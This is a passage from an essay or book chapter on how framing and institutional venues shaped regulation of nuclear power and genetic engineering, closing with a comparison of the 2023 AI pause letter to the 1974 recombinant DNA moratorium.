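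The ruling forced the Commission to rewrite its procedures, and for about a year and a half it issued hardly any licences. Its new chairman, James Schlesinger, declined to appeal and told industry executives that the agency would no longer fight their political battles. The judges had not said the plant was dangerous, and it opened in 1975 and still runs. But a group of local residents had used the courts, which the Joint Committee did not control, to change how every reactor in the country was licensed.

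Other venues opened quickly. During public hearings in 1972 and 1973, engineers from the Commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted emergency cooling systems would work as promised, and their expertise made these doubts hard to dismiss as ignorance. In 1974 Congress split up the Commission, giving its safety work to the new NRC and the job of promoting reactors to another agency. In 1977 Congress also abolished the Joint Committee and divided its responsibilities among committees that also handled the environment, energy prices and public works.

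In California, the state's power to restrict nuclear plants depended on the reason it gave. In 1976 it banned new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. The industry objected that only federal officials could regulate nuclear safety. The Supreme Court agreed about safety but upheld the ban in 1983, because states may decide whether a power plant makes economic sense. California had said it feared that unsolved waste problems would make reactors expensive. It would probably have lost if it had described the same ban as protection from radiation.

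### Two accidents and the arguments they strengthened

In October 1966, part of the core of the Fermi reactor near Detroit melted, but few Americans heard about it. Gamson and Modigliani, whose seven packages of argument about nuclear power are described earlier, wanted to know why later accidents meant so much more. They collected television news, newsmagazine articles, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns from 1945 onward. An even sample of those forty years would have contained little about nuclear power, so they concentrated on the weeks after events that prompted journalists to discuss it, such as President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech in 1953. They looked at four kinds of media because each suits different arguments. For example, it is easier to show in a cartoon that a reactor is dangerous than that it is a poor investment.

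Gamson and Modigliani found that the progress package had almost no competition until the end of the 1960s, so journalists had no ready story that fit the Fermi accident. Rival packages appeared during the 1970s, and when the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania failed on 28 March 1979, reporters could choose among several. Nisbet writes that public accountability and runaway technology became the main ways of interpreting the news. In Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, Nisbet cites a *Time* cover with an ominous picture of the plant and the headline "Nuclear Nightmare", and adds that reporters then looked for faulty construction and bad management at other plants. But the progress package survived, and Gamson and Modigliani describe the coverage after the accident as divided rather than hostile. It became more clearly unfavourable only after Chernobyl.

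The runaway argument gained strength from both accidents because operators had lost control of a reactor. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They believed the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, which had been working correctly, and about half of the core melted.

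The accountability argument grew stronger because investigators found that some people had known about the danger. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and operators there had made the same mistake, though with the reactor at low power. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors had warned colleagues to give operators clearer instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. Officials also minimised the risk and reassured people too much in their public statements, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *At Three Mile Island* (1979). Two days into the accident, the governor advised pregnant women and small children nearby to leave, and well over 100,000 people left, not just those he had advised to go. A task force of President Carter's accident commission later criticised both the plant's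 owner and the NRC for serving the public's right to information badly.

*Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004) describes an accident that wrecked a reactor but released very little radiation. Someone could reasonably conclude that the containment building had worked and that reactors were safer than critics feared, and still be furious with the company.

Chernobyl added visible harm. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell the world for two days, until workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout. Specialists had known for years that lowering the control rods, the normal way to stop a reactor, could briefly raise its power in certain conditions, but the Soviet operators had not known this. Supporters of nuclear power could use the accountability frame too, by blaming the disaster on a secretive dictatorship and an unusual design. Nisbet complains that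 few reporters compared Chernobyl with the much better record of American plants.

### What the public thought

*Time* covers are poor evidence of what the magazine's readers believed. *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, an article that reviewed more than 40 state and national polls, found that support for nuclear power did not erode after the accident. Most Americans had already thought a reactor accident likely, most criticised how officials handled this one, and most still believed engineers could solve the safety problems. The article suggests that people interpreted the accident according to what they already thought. Optimists noticed that nobody was hurt, and pessimists thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe. The polls therefore support only part of the common view, repeated in *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, that the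 accident greatly increased public concern and that the public successfully demanded more regulation.

Other figures look much worse for the industry. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that 58 percent of Americans were willing to have a nuclear plant in their community in 1971, but only 28 percent were in 1980. These figures are compatible with the earlier ones because they measure willingness to live near a reactor, and they cover most of a decade in which opposition was already growing. Allan Mazur found in 1981 that opposition had risen and fallen with the amount of press coverage, and that support recovered within about two months of the accident. The accident probably caused a sharp but brief rise in opposition, in addition to the slower rise already under way.

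Gamson and Modigliani noticed that people who had grown up with the progress package tended to have mixed feelings about nuclear power after Three Mile Island, while younger people, who had known it only as a controversy, were more often simply against it.

### Licensing after Three Mile Island

After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. It then required better operator training, clearer control rooms and dozens of other changes, including at half-built plants. Utilities set up their own institute to inspect one another's plants, since an accident at the worst plant would now hurt them all. The political scientist Thomas Birkland concluded in 1998 that Three Mile Island had little influence on the political agenda because its harm was hard to see, which may be true of Congress but is less true of the NRC.

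The evacuation rule had the largest political effect. From 1980 a plant needed a workable emergency plan for the area within about ten miles, and such plans normally depended on local police, schools and bus drivers. This gave local governments unintended power over nuclear plants. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, decided that no evacuation from the Shoreham plant could succeed and refused to help plan one. New York's governor backed the county. The owner finished the plant for more than $5 billion, but it never sold electricity commercially.

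Supporters of a technology can change venues too. When Massachusetts tried the same tactic against Seabrook, a plant just over the border in New Hampshire, the NRC decided that it could accept a plan written by the utility, and President Reagan ordered federal agencies to help when states would not. Seabrook received its licence in 1990.

### Orders fell before the accident

Many people who favour nuclear power blame fear for its decline. The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* quotes several of them, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, who attributes public hesitation to "unfounded fears". But as Hansen and Tickner's count of delayed reactors showed, the industry was in trouble well before Three Mile Island, and orders for new reactors had collapsed by then too:

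| Years | Image and venues | Reactor orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–68 | Commission and Joint Committee in firm control | 68 in three years |
| 1969–71 | Magazine titles turn unfavourable; Calvert Cliffs ruling | Orders continue |
| 1972–73 | Public hearings on emergency cooling | Record of about 40 in 1973 |
| 1974–78 | Congress breaks up the Commission and abolishes the Joint Committee | Four in 1975, two in 1978 |
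| 1979 | Three Mile Island | None, and none for decades afterwards |

The table also fits poorly with the image theory, because utilities placed a record number of orders after coverage had turned hostile and after the Calvert Cliffs ruling.

Demand for electricity explains the date much better. For decades it had grown by about 7 percent a year, enough to double in ten years. After the oil shock of 1973 it grew by perhaps 2.5 percent a year, which adds only 28 percent in ten years. A utility that had ordered reactors to meet the doubling now needed only about a quarter of the new capacity. Utilities also cancelled coal plants, which fear of meltdowns cannot explain. Del Pero adds that the companies had oversold the technology and had not expected customers to use less electricity when prices rose.

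High interest rates made delays more expensive. Suppose a utility borrows $1 billion on the first day of construction and repays it, with interest, when the plant opens. At 6 percent, a plant that takes six years costs $1.42 billion and one that takes twelve years costs $2.01 billion. At 12 percent, the figures are $1.97 billion and $3.90 billion. The same six-year delay therefore adds about $0.6 billion at the lower rate and $1.9 billion at the higher one. Real utilities borrow in stages, so the true effect is smaller but works the same way. Because delays and interest rates compounded each other, the blame can't be divided neatly between protesters and bankers. A lawsuit that a utility could have tolerated in 1966 might ruin it in 1980, and high interest rates would have hurt less if plants had opened on time.

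The nuclear industry's financial trouble may even have helped cause the protests. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* (2001) argues that the trouble came first, and that politicians and companies then defended the industry in public, which gave protesters a visible target. This argument fits the 1977 occupation of the Seabrook site fairly well but fits earlier opposition badly. In 1970, when orders for new plants were still booming, voters in Eugene, Oregon, delayed a proposed plant by four years.

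### Why France kept building

France had large protests too. In July 1977 tens of thousands of people marched on the site of an experimental reactor at Creys-Malville, and a police grenade killed a young teacher, Vital Michalon. France still completed 58 reactors, which supplied about three quarters of its electricity.

The prime minister, Pierre Messmer, had announced the main programme in March 1974, a few months after the oil shock and without a vote in parliament. One state-owned company ordered reactors of a few standard designs and ran them. French courts rarely interfered, and local councils had no veto. Delmas and Heiman attribute the difference between the two countries to whether the government could make promises that investors believed. An American official could promise a licence, but a judge, a new Congress or a county could block it. In France, far fewer institutions could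 reverse a decision.

This supports Baumgartner and Jones well, because French critics changed many people's image of nuclear power but had no institution to take their case to. But the French state also backed the company's loans, so the programme could survive high interest rates that ended private American projects. A comparison of two countries cannot separate these explanations. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb compares 18 industrial countries in the years before Chernobyl and lists public opinion, conflict among elites and the viability of the movement's goals among the factors that mattered. Elites could disagree in France too. François Mitterrand cancelled a plant at Plogoff, in Brittany, after winning the presidency in 1981, but then kept most of the programme.

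The framing of nuclear power explains little about how many reactors American utilities ordered in 1975, but it explains more about the rules that the surviving plants had to meet and who could enforce them. Falling demand would have led utilities to cancel reactors under any regulator. It does not explain why Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its safety regulation, or why the NRC had to consider whether Long Island could be evacuated. Those changes happened because critics had persuaded officials that the old decision-makers could not judge their own work.

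### The image recovers

Attitudes to nuclear power began to improve again in 2001, when blackouts in California gave the Bush administration a reason to promote it as a route to energy independence. Energy independence was one of Gamson and Modigliani's original packages, and it was now back in use after two decades. The September 11 attacks then made people think of reactors as targets. Within a few years, supporters were also using a newer argument, that reactors produce electricity without carbon dioxide. The industry pushed hard for this change, and companies and unions connected with it spent more than $600 million on lobbying in about a decade, according to a count Nisbet cites.

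Nisbet also reports that utilities had submitted more than 20 applications for new reactors as of 2007. Only two of these reactors produced power, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Cheap natural gas had removed the reason to build most of the others. Utilities had ordered reactors in 1973 despite nuclear power's worse image, and its better image in the 2000s did not guarantee construction. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* counts 420 operating reactors worldwide in 1989 and 443 in 2019.

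Even so, American support for nuclear energy kept rising, from 44 percent in 2016 to 61 percent in 2025 in Gallup's polls. The historian Spencer Weart, quoted in Physics World, thinks the worst accidents eventually reduced public concern. He argues that they put an end to the industry's grandest promises and most construction, so the opposing movement had little left to oppose, and people born after 1986 grew up hearing much less about reactors. In *Nuclear Cognition*, De Kirby and Nordhaus (2022) add that most people rarely think about nuclear energy and tend to take their opinions from their party or culture. If so, the new support may be shallow, and another accident could reverse it.

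European leaders have also changed how they talk about nuclear power. Germany decided to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, and shut the last of them in 2023. *Risk to Reward* (Ainsworth, 2026) notes that Chancellor Friedrich Merz now calls the decision a "serious strategic mistake", and that the president of the European Commission has expressed similar regret.

American law has changed more. In 2024, large majorities of both parties in Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which lowered fees for developers of new reactor designs and told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to overhaul its regulations. In the order, he criticized the NRC for guarding against remote risks while ignoring the drawbacks of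 doing without reactors, repeating the old argument that holding back does more harm. The next month, he dismissed one of the five commissioners.

These reforms probably came more from lobbying, worries about energy supply and the electricity needs of data centres than from voter pressure. *Beyond Public Opinion*, a thesis on more than 700 bills in state legislatures, found little sign that public support drives nuclear laws. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. The reactor had closed in 2019 because it was losing money, and its owner now plans to restart it.

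The reforms have moved the NRC some way toward the model of the Atomic Energy Commission by making it answer for reactors it delays as well as accidents it fails to prevent, though it still has no duty to promote reactors. If one of the new reactors has a serious accident, critics will ask whether the 18-month deadline led inspectors to miss something, and they will be able to make the accountability argument again whether or not the deadline contributed.

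## Genetic engineering: one technology, two systems of regulation

American officials both promoted and regulated nuclear power until critics persuaded Congress to separate the two jobs. Genetic engineering began with a similar arrangement, in which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded most of the research and also wrote its safety rules. Congress left this arrangement in place. The scientists themselves had asked for the rules, before any accident, and had asked for help with only one problem, the risk that an altered microbe would escape from a laboratory and make people ill.

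### A letter from eleven scientists

By the early 1970s, biochemists could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University was working with SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in other animals. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists grow in flasks and that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain his staff were safe, so he put off further work.

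Other researchers went ahead. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues made *E. coli* resistant to the antibiotic tetracycline by inserting a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another. Biologists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974. According to Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before*, David Baltimore, a member of the group, recalled that even the simplest scenarios were "frightening enough" that the group did not want certain experiments done at all.

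The result was a one-page letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria the ability to resist antibiotics or make toxins, if their strain did not already have it
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria

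The signers asked only for careful thought before anyone put other animal DNA into bacteria. They also wanted the NIH to test the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and might be holding up worthwhile science.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as "universally observed".

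### Walls, airlocks and weakened bacteria

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. Michael Rogers, one of the journalists, recalls contentious sessions in *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI* (2023), and a fear that Congress would write much harsher rules if the scientists failed to write their own. On the last day, the scientists voted to let most of the research resume under strict conditions. The NIH announced guidelines based on their recommendations in June 1976.

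The guidelines required two barriers, one physical and one biological. The physical barrier had four levels, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out (P4). A P3 laboratory kept its air pressure below that of the rooms outside, so that air leaked in rather than out. The biological barrier was the microbe itself. At the lowest level, EK1, researchers used a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human bowel. At EK2 they used a strain weakened so that only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, and at EK3 they had to confirm this by feeding it to animals.

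A rough calculation shows why one barrier was not enough. A litre of dense culture contains about a trillion bacteria. If someone poured a litre of EK2 culture down the sink, about 10,000 bacteria would survive (1 trillion ÷ 100 million). If the laboratory's filters and procedures let only one bacterium in a million out of the building, a million would escape, and the expected number of survivors would be 0.01, or roughly one for every hundred such accidents. This assumes that the barriers fail independently. The risk would be much higher in a careless laboratory that both mislabelled its strains and propped its doors open.

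The NIH could enforce the rules by withholding grants, but it had no such power over a company that paid for its own research. Members of Congress proposed several laws to close the gap, but none passed. Within a few years, experience suggested the danger was small, and the NIH relaxed the guidelines. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret the moratorium as an overreaction. Berg thought the early caution had helped the field because it reassured the public and gave everyone the same rules.

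### Cambridge holds its own hearing

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. On the evening that federal officials announced the guidelines, the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, opened a public hearing on the research. He warned of monsters and asked whether this was Dr Frankenstein's dream. But he also made a version of the accountability argument, saying that the public should take a major part in the debate because nobody "has a monopoly on the interests at stake".

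The city set up a review board of residents who did not work with recombinant DNA. The city threatened to ban the research if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. The board met in public twice a week through the autumn. At some meetings scientists explained their experiments, and at others the board held debates between people who wanted different safety rules. In February 1977 the city council unanimously passed an ordinance that went further than the NIH's rules by creating a local biohazards committee and requiring regular inspections. It also applied to everyone in the city, including companies. Ann Arbor, Princeton, San Diego and several other places held similar debates.

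Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that the scientists' self-policing was only a small part of what made the research acceptable, and that the ordinance helped Cambridge become a centre of the biotechnology industry. The second claim is hard to test, because Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted biotechnology companies to the city anyway. Some of the scientists had feared that the ordinance would drive these companies away, but it did not.

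Even in Cambridge, though, where residents had won a say in the decision, the board still mostly discussed how to keep bacteria inside a building.

### What "safety" left out

People were asking wider questions well before the 1974 letter, which contains none of them. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, the phrase "human genetic engineering" had become common by 1973, when the journal *Medical World News* promised readers "No Brave New World". *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a session on the political and social implications of the work at a 1971 summer school in Sicily, where Berg and about eighty biologists argued over beer until midnight about its hazards and prospects. *A Controversy On Tape* lists two more questions that nobody could answer with confidence: whether it was ethical to move genes between species, and whether the technique would lead to the engineering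 of people.

It also doesn't cover ownership. In November 1974, less than four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter, Stanford applied for a patent on their method. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and in 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that an inventor could patent a living microbe. By then the people who would profit from genetic engineering were already forming an industry, and no public body had considered whether they should own what they made.

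Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, and so were making public policy in private. Nisbet and Huge, drawing on the political scientist Adam Sheingate and the legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff, argue that once officials had defined the problem as technical, that definition was hard to undo, because it gave them a reason to consult only technical experts, who went on defining it the same way.

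Berg replied to such criticism that the meeting had been short and that uses such as altering human embryos were still far off. He also doubted that scientists could repeat Asilomar for subjects on which people's values conflict. In a 2008 essay quoted in InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*, he wrote that a conference seeking consensus on such subjects would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation". Scientists can't settle whether anyone should own a bacterium by experiment, as they can with the question of whether a weakened one survives in a sewer.

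This is a good defence of a four-day meeting, but a much weaker one of what American officials did over the next twenty years, when the applications were no longer far off and they had plenty of time. They could have opened a separate forum for the other questions, but they mostly did not, apart from some ethics research that the government later funded alongside the mapping of human genes.

### Regulating the product

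In the early 1980s, companies and universities began asking to release altered organisms outdoors, where P3 air pressure could not contain them. Opponents sued, California residents protested, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disputed the NIH's authority, and members of the House of Representatives held hearings. The Reagan administration, which disliked new regulation and feared that Congress would impose it, settled the matter in 1986 with a policy called the Coordinated Framework.

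The framework rests on a distinction that still divides regulators. *Product-based* regulation assesses what a finished product does, while *process-based* regulation applies rules according to how it was made. For example, two varieties of sunflower might survive the same weedkiller, one produced by a breeder who soaked seeds in a chemical that causes random mutations and the other by an engineer who inserted a bacterial gene. A product-based regulator treats them alike because farmers will spray both with the same weedkiller and any resistant weeds will cause the same problems. A process-based regulator may let the first onto the market with few questions and require years of tests for the second.

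Supporters of the product-based approach say that rules should be based on a product's traits because the risk comes from those traits. Supporters of the process-based approach answer that a new method can have unexpected effects that nobody knows how to look for in the product, and that many people care about the method itself.

Reagan's officials chose to regulate the product rather than the method used to make it. They divided responsibility among the EPA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Agriculture, under existing laws. In practice, the American system never fully followed this principle. For example, the Department of Agriculture's rules applied to plants containing DNA from a plant pest. Many engineers used such DNA as a tool, so the method could still determine whether a plant needed a permit.

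The FDA's decisions then set precedents. In 1992 the agency decided that most engineered foods did not need its approval before going on sale. In 1993 it approved rBST, an engineered hormone that makes cows give more milk, without requiring a label. Small dairy farmers feared for their livelihoods, but the agency ruled that it could not consider social or economic effects when deciding on approval or labelling. People who objected to genetic engineering on moral grounds, or because of its effects on farmers, now had no American agency to complain to.

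### Business news

Nisbet and Huge looked in the press for the reason so few Americans minded. They started with the issue-attention cycle, a 1972 model by the economist Anthony Downs. In this model, an event sets off public alarm and enthusiasm for a solution, then interest fades as people tire of the subject, but the institutions created in the meantime remain. Downs did not explain very well what drives the cycle, so Nisbet and Huge proposed a mechanism that connects the venue, the journalist and the frame.

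While an agency makes the decisions, few people take part and technical arguments work best. Editors leave the subject to science and business reporters, who write about approvals, research and share prices. These articles have no obvious villain or climax, so they are short and infrequent, and outsiders have little reason to get involved. If the decision moves to Congress or the White House, many more groups can take part, and moral arguments become more effective. Editors assign political reporters, who write about who is winning. These reporters have more space to fill, and their stories have a natural ending, such as a vote. The added coverage draws in more participants. Eventually the politicians find the details too technical and hand the decision back to an agency, and attention falls.

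Both sides understand this, at least roughly. People who like the current rules have an interest in keeping the subject dull.

The first of the 767 articles from the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* was the only one published in 1978. The annual count reached 31 in 1987, fell below 20 for most of the 1990s and rose again at the end of the decade, after protests in Europe and a report that monarch butterflies had died after eating pollen from modified corn. It peaked at 155 in 2000. That year the two newspapers also printed 403 articles on nuclear energy, 324 on the Human Genome Project, 196 on the Y2K computer fault and 120 on Steven Spielberg.

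In the first period, up to 1987, articles scored an average of 1.48 for policy and regulatory background and 0.02 for ethics, on a scale from 0 to 2. Across 86 articles, an average of 0.02 means a total score of 2, so either two articles mentioned the ethics of altering crops or one made it the main subject. At the time, the government was deciding what kinds of objection would count.

Research on human embryonic stem cells makes a useful contrast, because it went from obscurity to nearly 500 articles in the two newspapers in 2001:

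| Frame | Plant biotechnology, highest mean in any period | Stem cells, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and regulatory background | 1.48 (1980–87) | 0.70 |
| Markets and competitiveness | 1.21 (1995–97) | 0.12 |
| Political strategy and conflict | 0.63 (2003–04) | 1.02 |
| Ethics and morality | 0.38 (2003–04) | 0.62 |

The two technologies were also covered by different kinds of reporters. Political and general reporters wrote 25 percent of the stem cell coverage, but 12 percent of the coverage of plant biotechnology at its peak. Business reporters wrote 14 percent of the plant articles in the first period and 40 percent in the last. Ethics was more prominent on the opinion pages, with a mean prominence of 0.88 in guest columns, compared with 0.14 in articles by business reporters.

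The figures support the model's link between venue and attention better than its link between journalist and frame. Political reporters who covered plant biotechnology had a mean of 0.51 for strategy, hardly more than the business reporters' 0.46, and they wrote about ethics even less. On stem cells, political reporters had a mean of 1.6 for strategy, probably because there was a political fight to report and there wasn't one over plant biotechnology. President Bush had to decide in 2001 whether to fund stem cell research, and the issue divided Americans along the same lines as abortion.

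Newspaper coverage of plants did include doubts, and scientific uncertainty had a mean of 1.17 in the first period. These doubts were mostly about safety, which the agencies had agreed to discuss.

### StarLink changes a company more than the rules

Larry Bohlen, an environmental campaigner, set out to break this pattern. He suspected that StarLink, the animal-feed corn, was getting into human food. The EPA had not allowed this because StarLink contains a protein that breaks down slowly in digestion, as some allergens do. In 2000 a coalition of campaign groups paid a laboratory to test taco shells, and the laboratory found StarLink. Bohlen then searched a newspaper database for a sympathetic reporter and chose Marc Kaufman of the *Washington Post*, who checked the claim with government scientists and published the story on 18 September.

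The discovery of StarLink corn in taco shells looked like an almost ideal focusing event. The food was familiar, the corn was plainly illegal in it, and campaigners, not regulators, had exposed the problem. Kraft recalled its taco shells within four days, and other companies recalled millions of boxes. Aventis, which had developed StarLink, dismissed three senior executives of its crop division and put the division up for sale, with losses estimated at $100 million.

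The regulations barely changed. The EPA announced that it would no longer approve a crop only for animal feed, which fixed that particular fault. But it and the other agencies kept the product-based system. Congressman Dennis Kucinich introduced bills every year to require labels and more testing, and all of them failed.

Bohlen's timing was unlucky because the disputed presidential election that autumn crowded out most other news. Editors also treated StarLink as a story about recalls and share prices. Even when news reports that December revealed that the EPA had known of the contamination as early as 1997, editors did not pursue a possible cover-up. Nisbet and Huge emphasise both the election and the editors' choices. The lack of a victim may have mattered more. Some people reported allergic reactions, but the Centers for Disease Control tested blood from 17 of them and found no sign of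 an allergy to the StarLink protein. Three Mile Island also had few visible victims and still changed nuclear regulation greatly. But by 1979 Congress had broken up the old nuclear agency, and critics could turn to courts, counties and state governments. Critics of StarLink had found a breach of the rules, which was an argument for enforcing them, but they had nowhere to argue that the rules addressed the wrong question.

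Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically engineered food. Food companies that feared different labelling rules in each state then helped persuade Congress to set a national standard in 2016.

### Europe regulates the method

European governments had involved consumer groups, trade unions and environmentalists from early on, and defined genetic modification as a process with social consequences of its own. From 1990, modified organisms needed special authorisation because of how they were made. In 1998 ministers stopped approving new modified crops because several governments refused to vote for any approval until stricter rules existed. Nisbet and Huge attribute this de facto moratorium to a labelling and tracing system set up that year, but that was a less direct cause, and the full tracing rules came only in 2003.

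The two continents differed in recent experience as well as in legal definition. In 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. Europeans therefore had fresh reason to distrust similar assurances about modified food. Prince Charles spoke against the crops, protesters in France attacked them as a product of globalisation, and a scientist said on British television that modified potatoes had harmed rats. Process-based law gave opponents a way to act on these objections, though it did not create them. Europe's resistance made an impression far beyond farming, and some people predicted that nanotechnology would face the same opposition.

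In 2003 the United States complained to the World Trade Organization about the EU's delay in approving genetically modified products. The EU resumed approvals the next year, and in 2006 a panel ruled that the delay had broken trade rules. European farmers still planted very few modified crops. Soon after 2000, American farmers were already growing modified varieties on about a quarter of their corn land and more than two thirds of their soybean and cotton land.

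Gene editing made the European definition awkward. Tools such as CRISPR, described in 2012, can change a few letters of a plant's DNA and leave no foreign DNA behind. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made this way fell under the law on genetically modified organisms. Plants bred by irradiating seeds remained exempt because of their long record of safe use, although radiation causes many more changes, in places breeders can't choose.

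On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to Regulation 2026/1388, which creates two categories of edited plant. Category 1 plants have a limited number and type of changes, which could also have come about through conventional breeding. Once officials confirm that a plant qualifies, they treat it largely as a conventional plant. All other edited plants are category 2 and still need a risk assessment, authorisation, tracing and labels, and a national government may forbid farmers to grow them.

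The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) describes this as a move to regulating plants by their final genetic make-up rather than by how they were made. That is true of the line between the categories, but other parts of the law still depend on the method:

| Plant | Purely product-based rules | EU until July 2028 | EU from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought tolerance from a small edit | Treated as any drought-tolerant plant | Full GMO rules | Category 1 |
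| Weedkiller tolerance from a small edit | Treated as any weedkiller-tolerant plant | Full GMO rules | Category 2 |
| Weedkiller tolerance from chemical mutation | Treated as any weedkiller-tolerant plant | Exempt from GMO rules | Exempt from GMO rules |
| Gene inserted from a bacterium | Depends on the trait it gives | Full GMO rules | Full GMO rules |

The second and third rows could describe plants that behave identically in a field. Parliament insisted on excluding edited plants that tolerate weedkillers or make insecticides from category 1, which has more to do with the kind of farming people want than with how much DNA has changed. Organic farmers are not allowed to use edited plants of either category. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) also lists several provisions on ownership. Anyone seeking category 1 status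 must declare the relevant patents, and the European Commission must study how patents affect breeders and farmers. The Asilomar meeting and the American framework left these questions out, while Europe has kept them in its law even as it loosens it.

According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but edited plants remain under the old rules until it starts to apply on 17 July 2028. The Commission still has to write the detailed procedures. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2024), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, point out that edited farm animals and microbes have no comparable route to market.

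Opponents of the EU's new GMO rules have already turned to the courts. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that the EU's courts published two challenges in September 2026, one from the government of Slovakia and one from a group that includes German organic breeders. Nisbet and Huge suggested in 2006 that international trade might push American rules toward everyone else's, but so far European rules have moved more than American ones.

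### Two letters asking for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group led by Max Tegmark, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute cited a precedent for such a pause in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023): "Look no further than the 1975 Asilomar Conference."

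| | 1974 letter | 2023 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Written by | A committee of the National Academy of Sciences | Staff of a campaign group, with AI experts |
| Signed by | 11 scientists, several of them doing the research | More than 1,100 people at first, eventually over 30,000 |
| Request | Put off two kinds of experiment | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| The pause would end | When scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them | After at least six months |
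| Who could enforce it | The NIH, through its grants | Nobody, unless governments stepped in |
| What followed | Scientists complied, and the NIH issued rules within two years | No leading company paused because of it |

Berg, Cohen and Boyer were asking others to stop work that they were stopping themselves, whereas most people who signed the 2023 letter had no such work to stop. Fortune (2023) named two heads of AI companies among the early signers, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Elon Musk signed in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. The long list of names made the letter famous but also easier to ridicule, because pranksters had added people who never signed.

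The 1974 request was also easier to obey than the request to pause training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". A biologist knew whether an experiment would put a virus gene into a plasmid. The Future of Life Institute conceded that its threshold was hard to define, and suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy. Companies keep those figures private, so they could not have confirmed that their rivals had stopped.

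Funding is the most important difference between the two cases. One agency paid for most of the American research in 1974, and a scientist who paused for a few months lost little if competitors did the same. The AI companies had separate investors, and each expected to lose customers if it stopped alone. The institute argued that six months was too short for others to catch up. That may have been true of foreign laboratories, but it would not have reassured Google about OpenAI.

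An earlier attempt at restraint failed for similar reasons. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked physicists to stop publishing results on nuclear fission. Some refused, and he had no way to compel them. When Soviet physicists noticed that articles on fission were disappearing from an American journal, they took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible and pressed their government harder. Berg asked for more than Szilard had, because he wanted people to stop the work itself, but he could rely on a body that controlled the funding.

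Almost everyone at Asilomar was a researcher, and the meeting could only make recommendations. The prohibitions came from the NIH, and in Cambridge from a city council that was prepared to ban the work. The institute's account describes scientists and government experts meeting "to prohibit certain experiments", which makes the precedent look more convenient than it was.

The 2023 letter brought fears about advanced AI into newspapers that had rarely discussed them, and governments became noticeably more interested that year, although ChatGPT's popularity would probably have had much the same result without it. A year later, the Future of Life Institute (2024) had given up on voluntary restraint, writing that developers cared mainly about speed and that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside".

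## The internet: child protection, free speech and legal immunity

Congress first tried to make the internet safe in February 1996, when about 40 million people used it and neither Google nor Facebook existed. Its members had heard that the internet was a new territory for business and free speech, which officials would ruin by interfering, and that it let strangers send pornography to ten-year-olds. Many believed both stories. Officials also warned of a crippling cyberattack, a "digital Pearl Harbor", but fear for children did more to push Congress into legislating. The law it passed also reflected the hopeful story about business and free speech.

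### The cyberporn study

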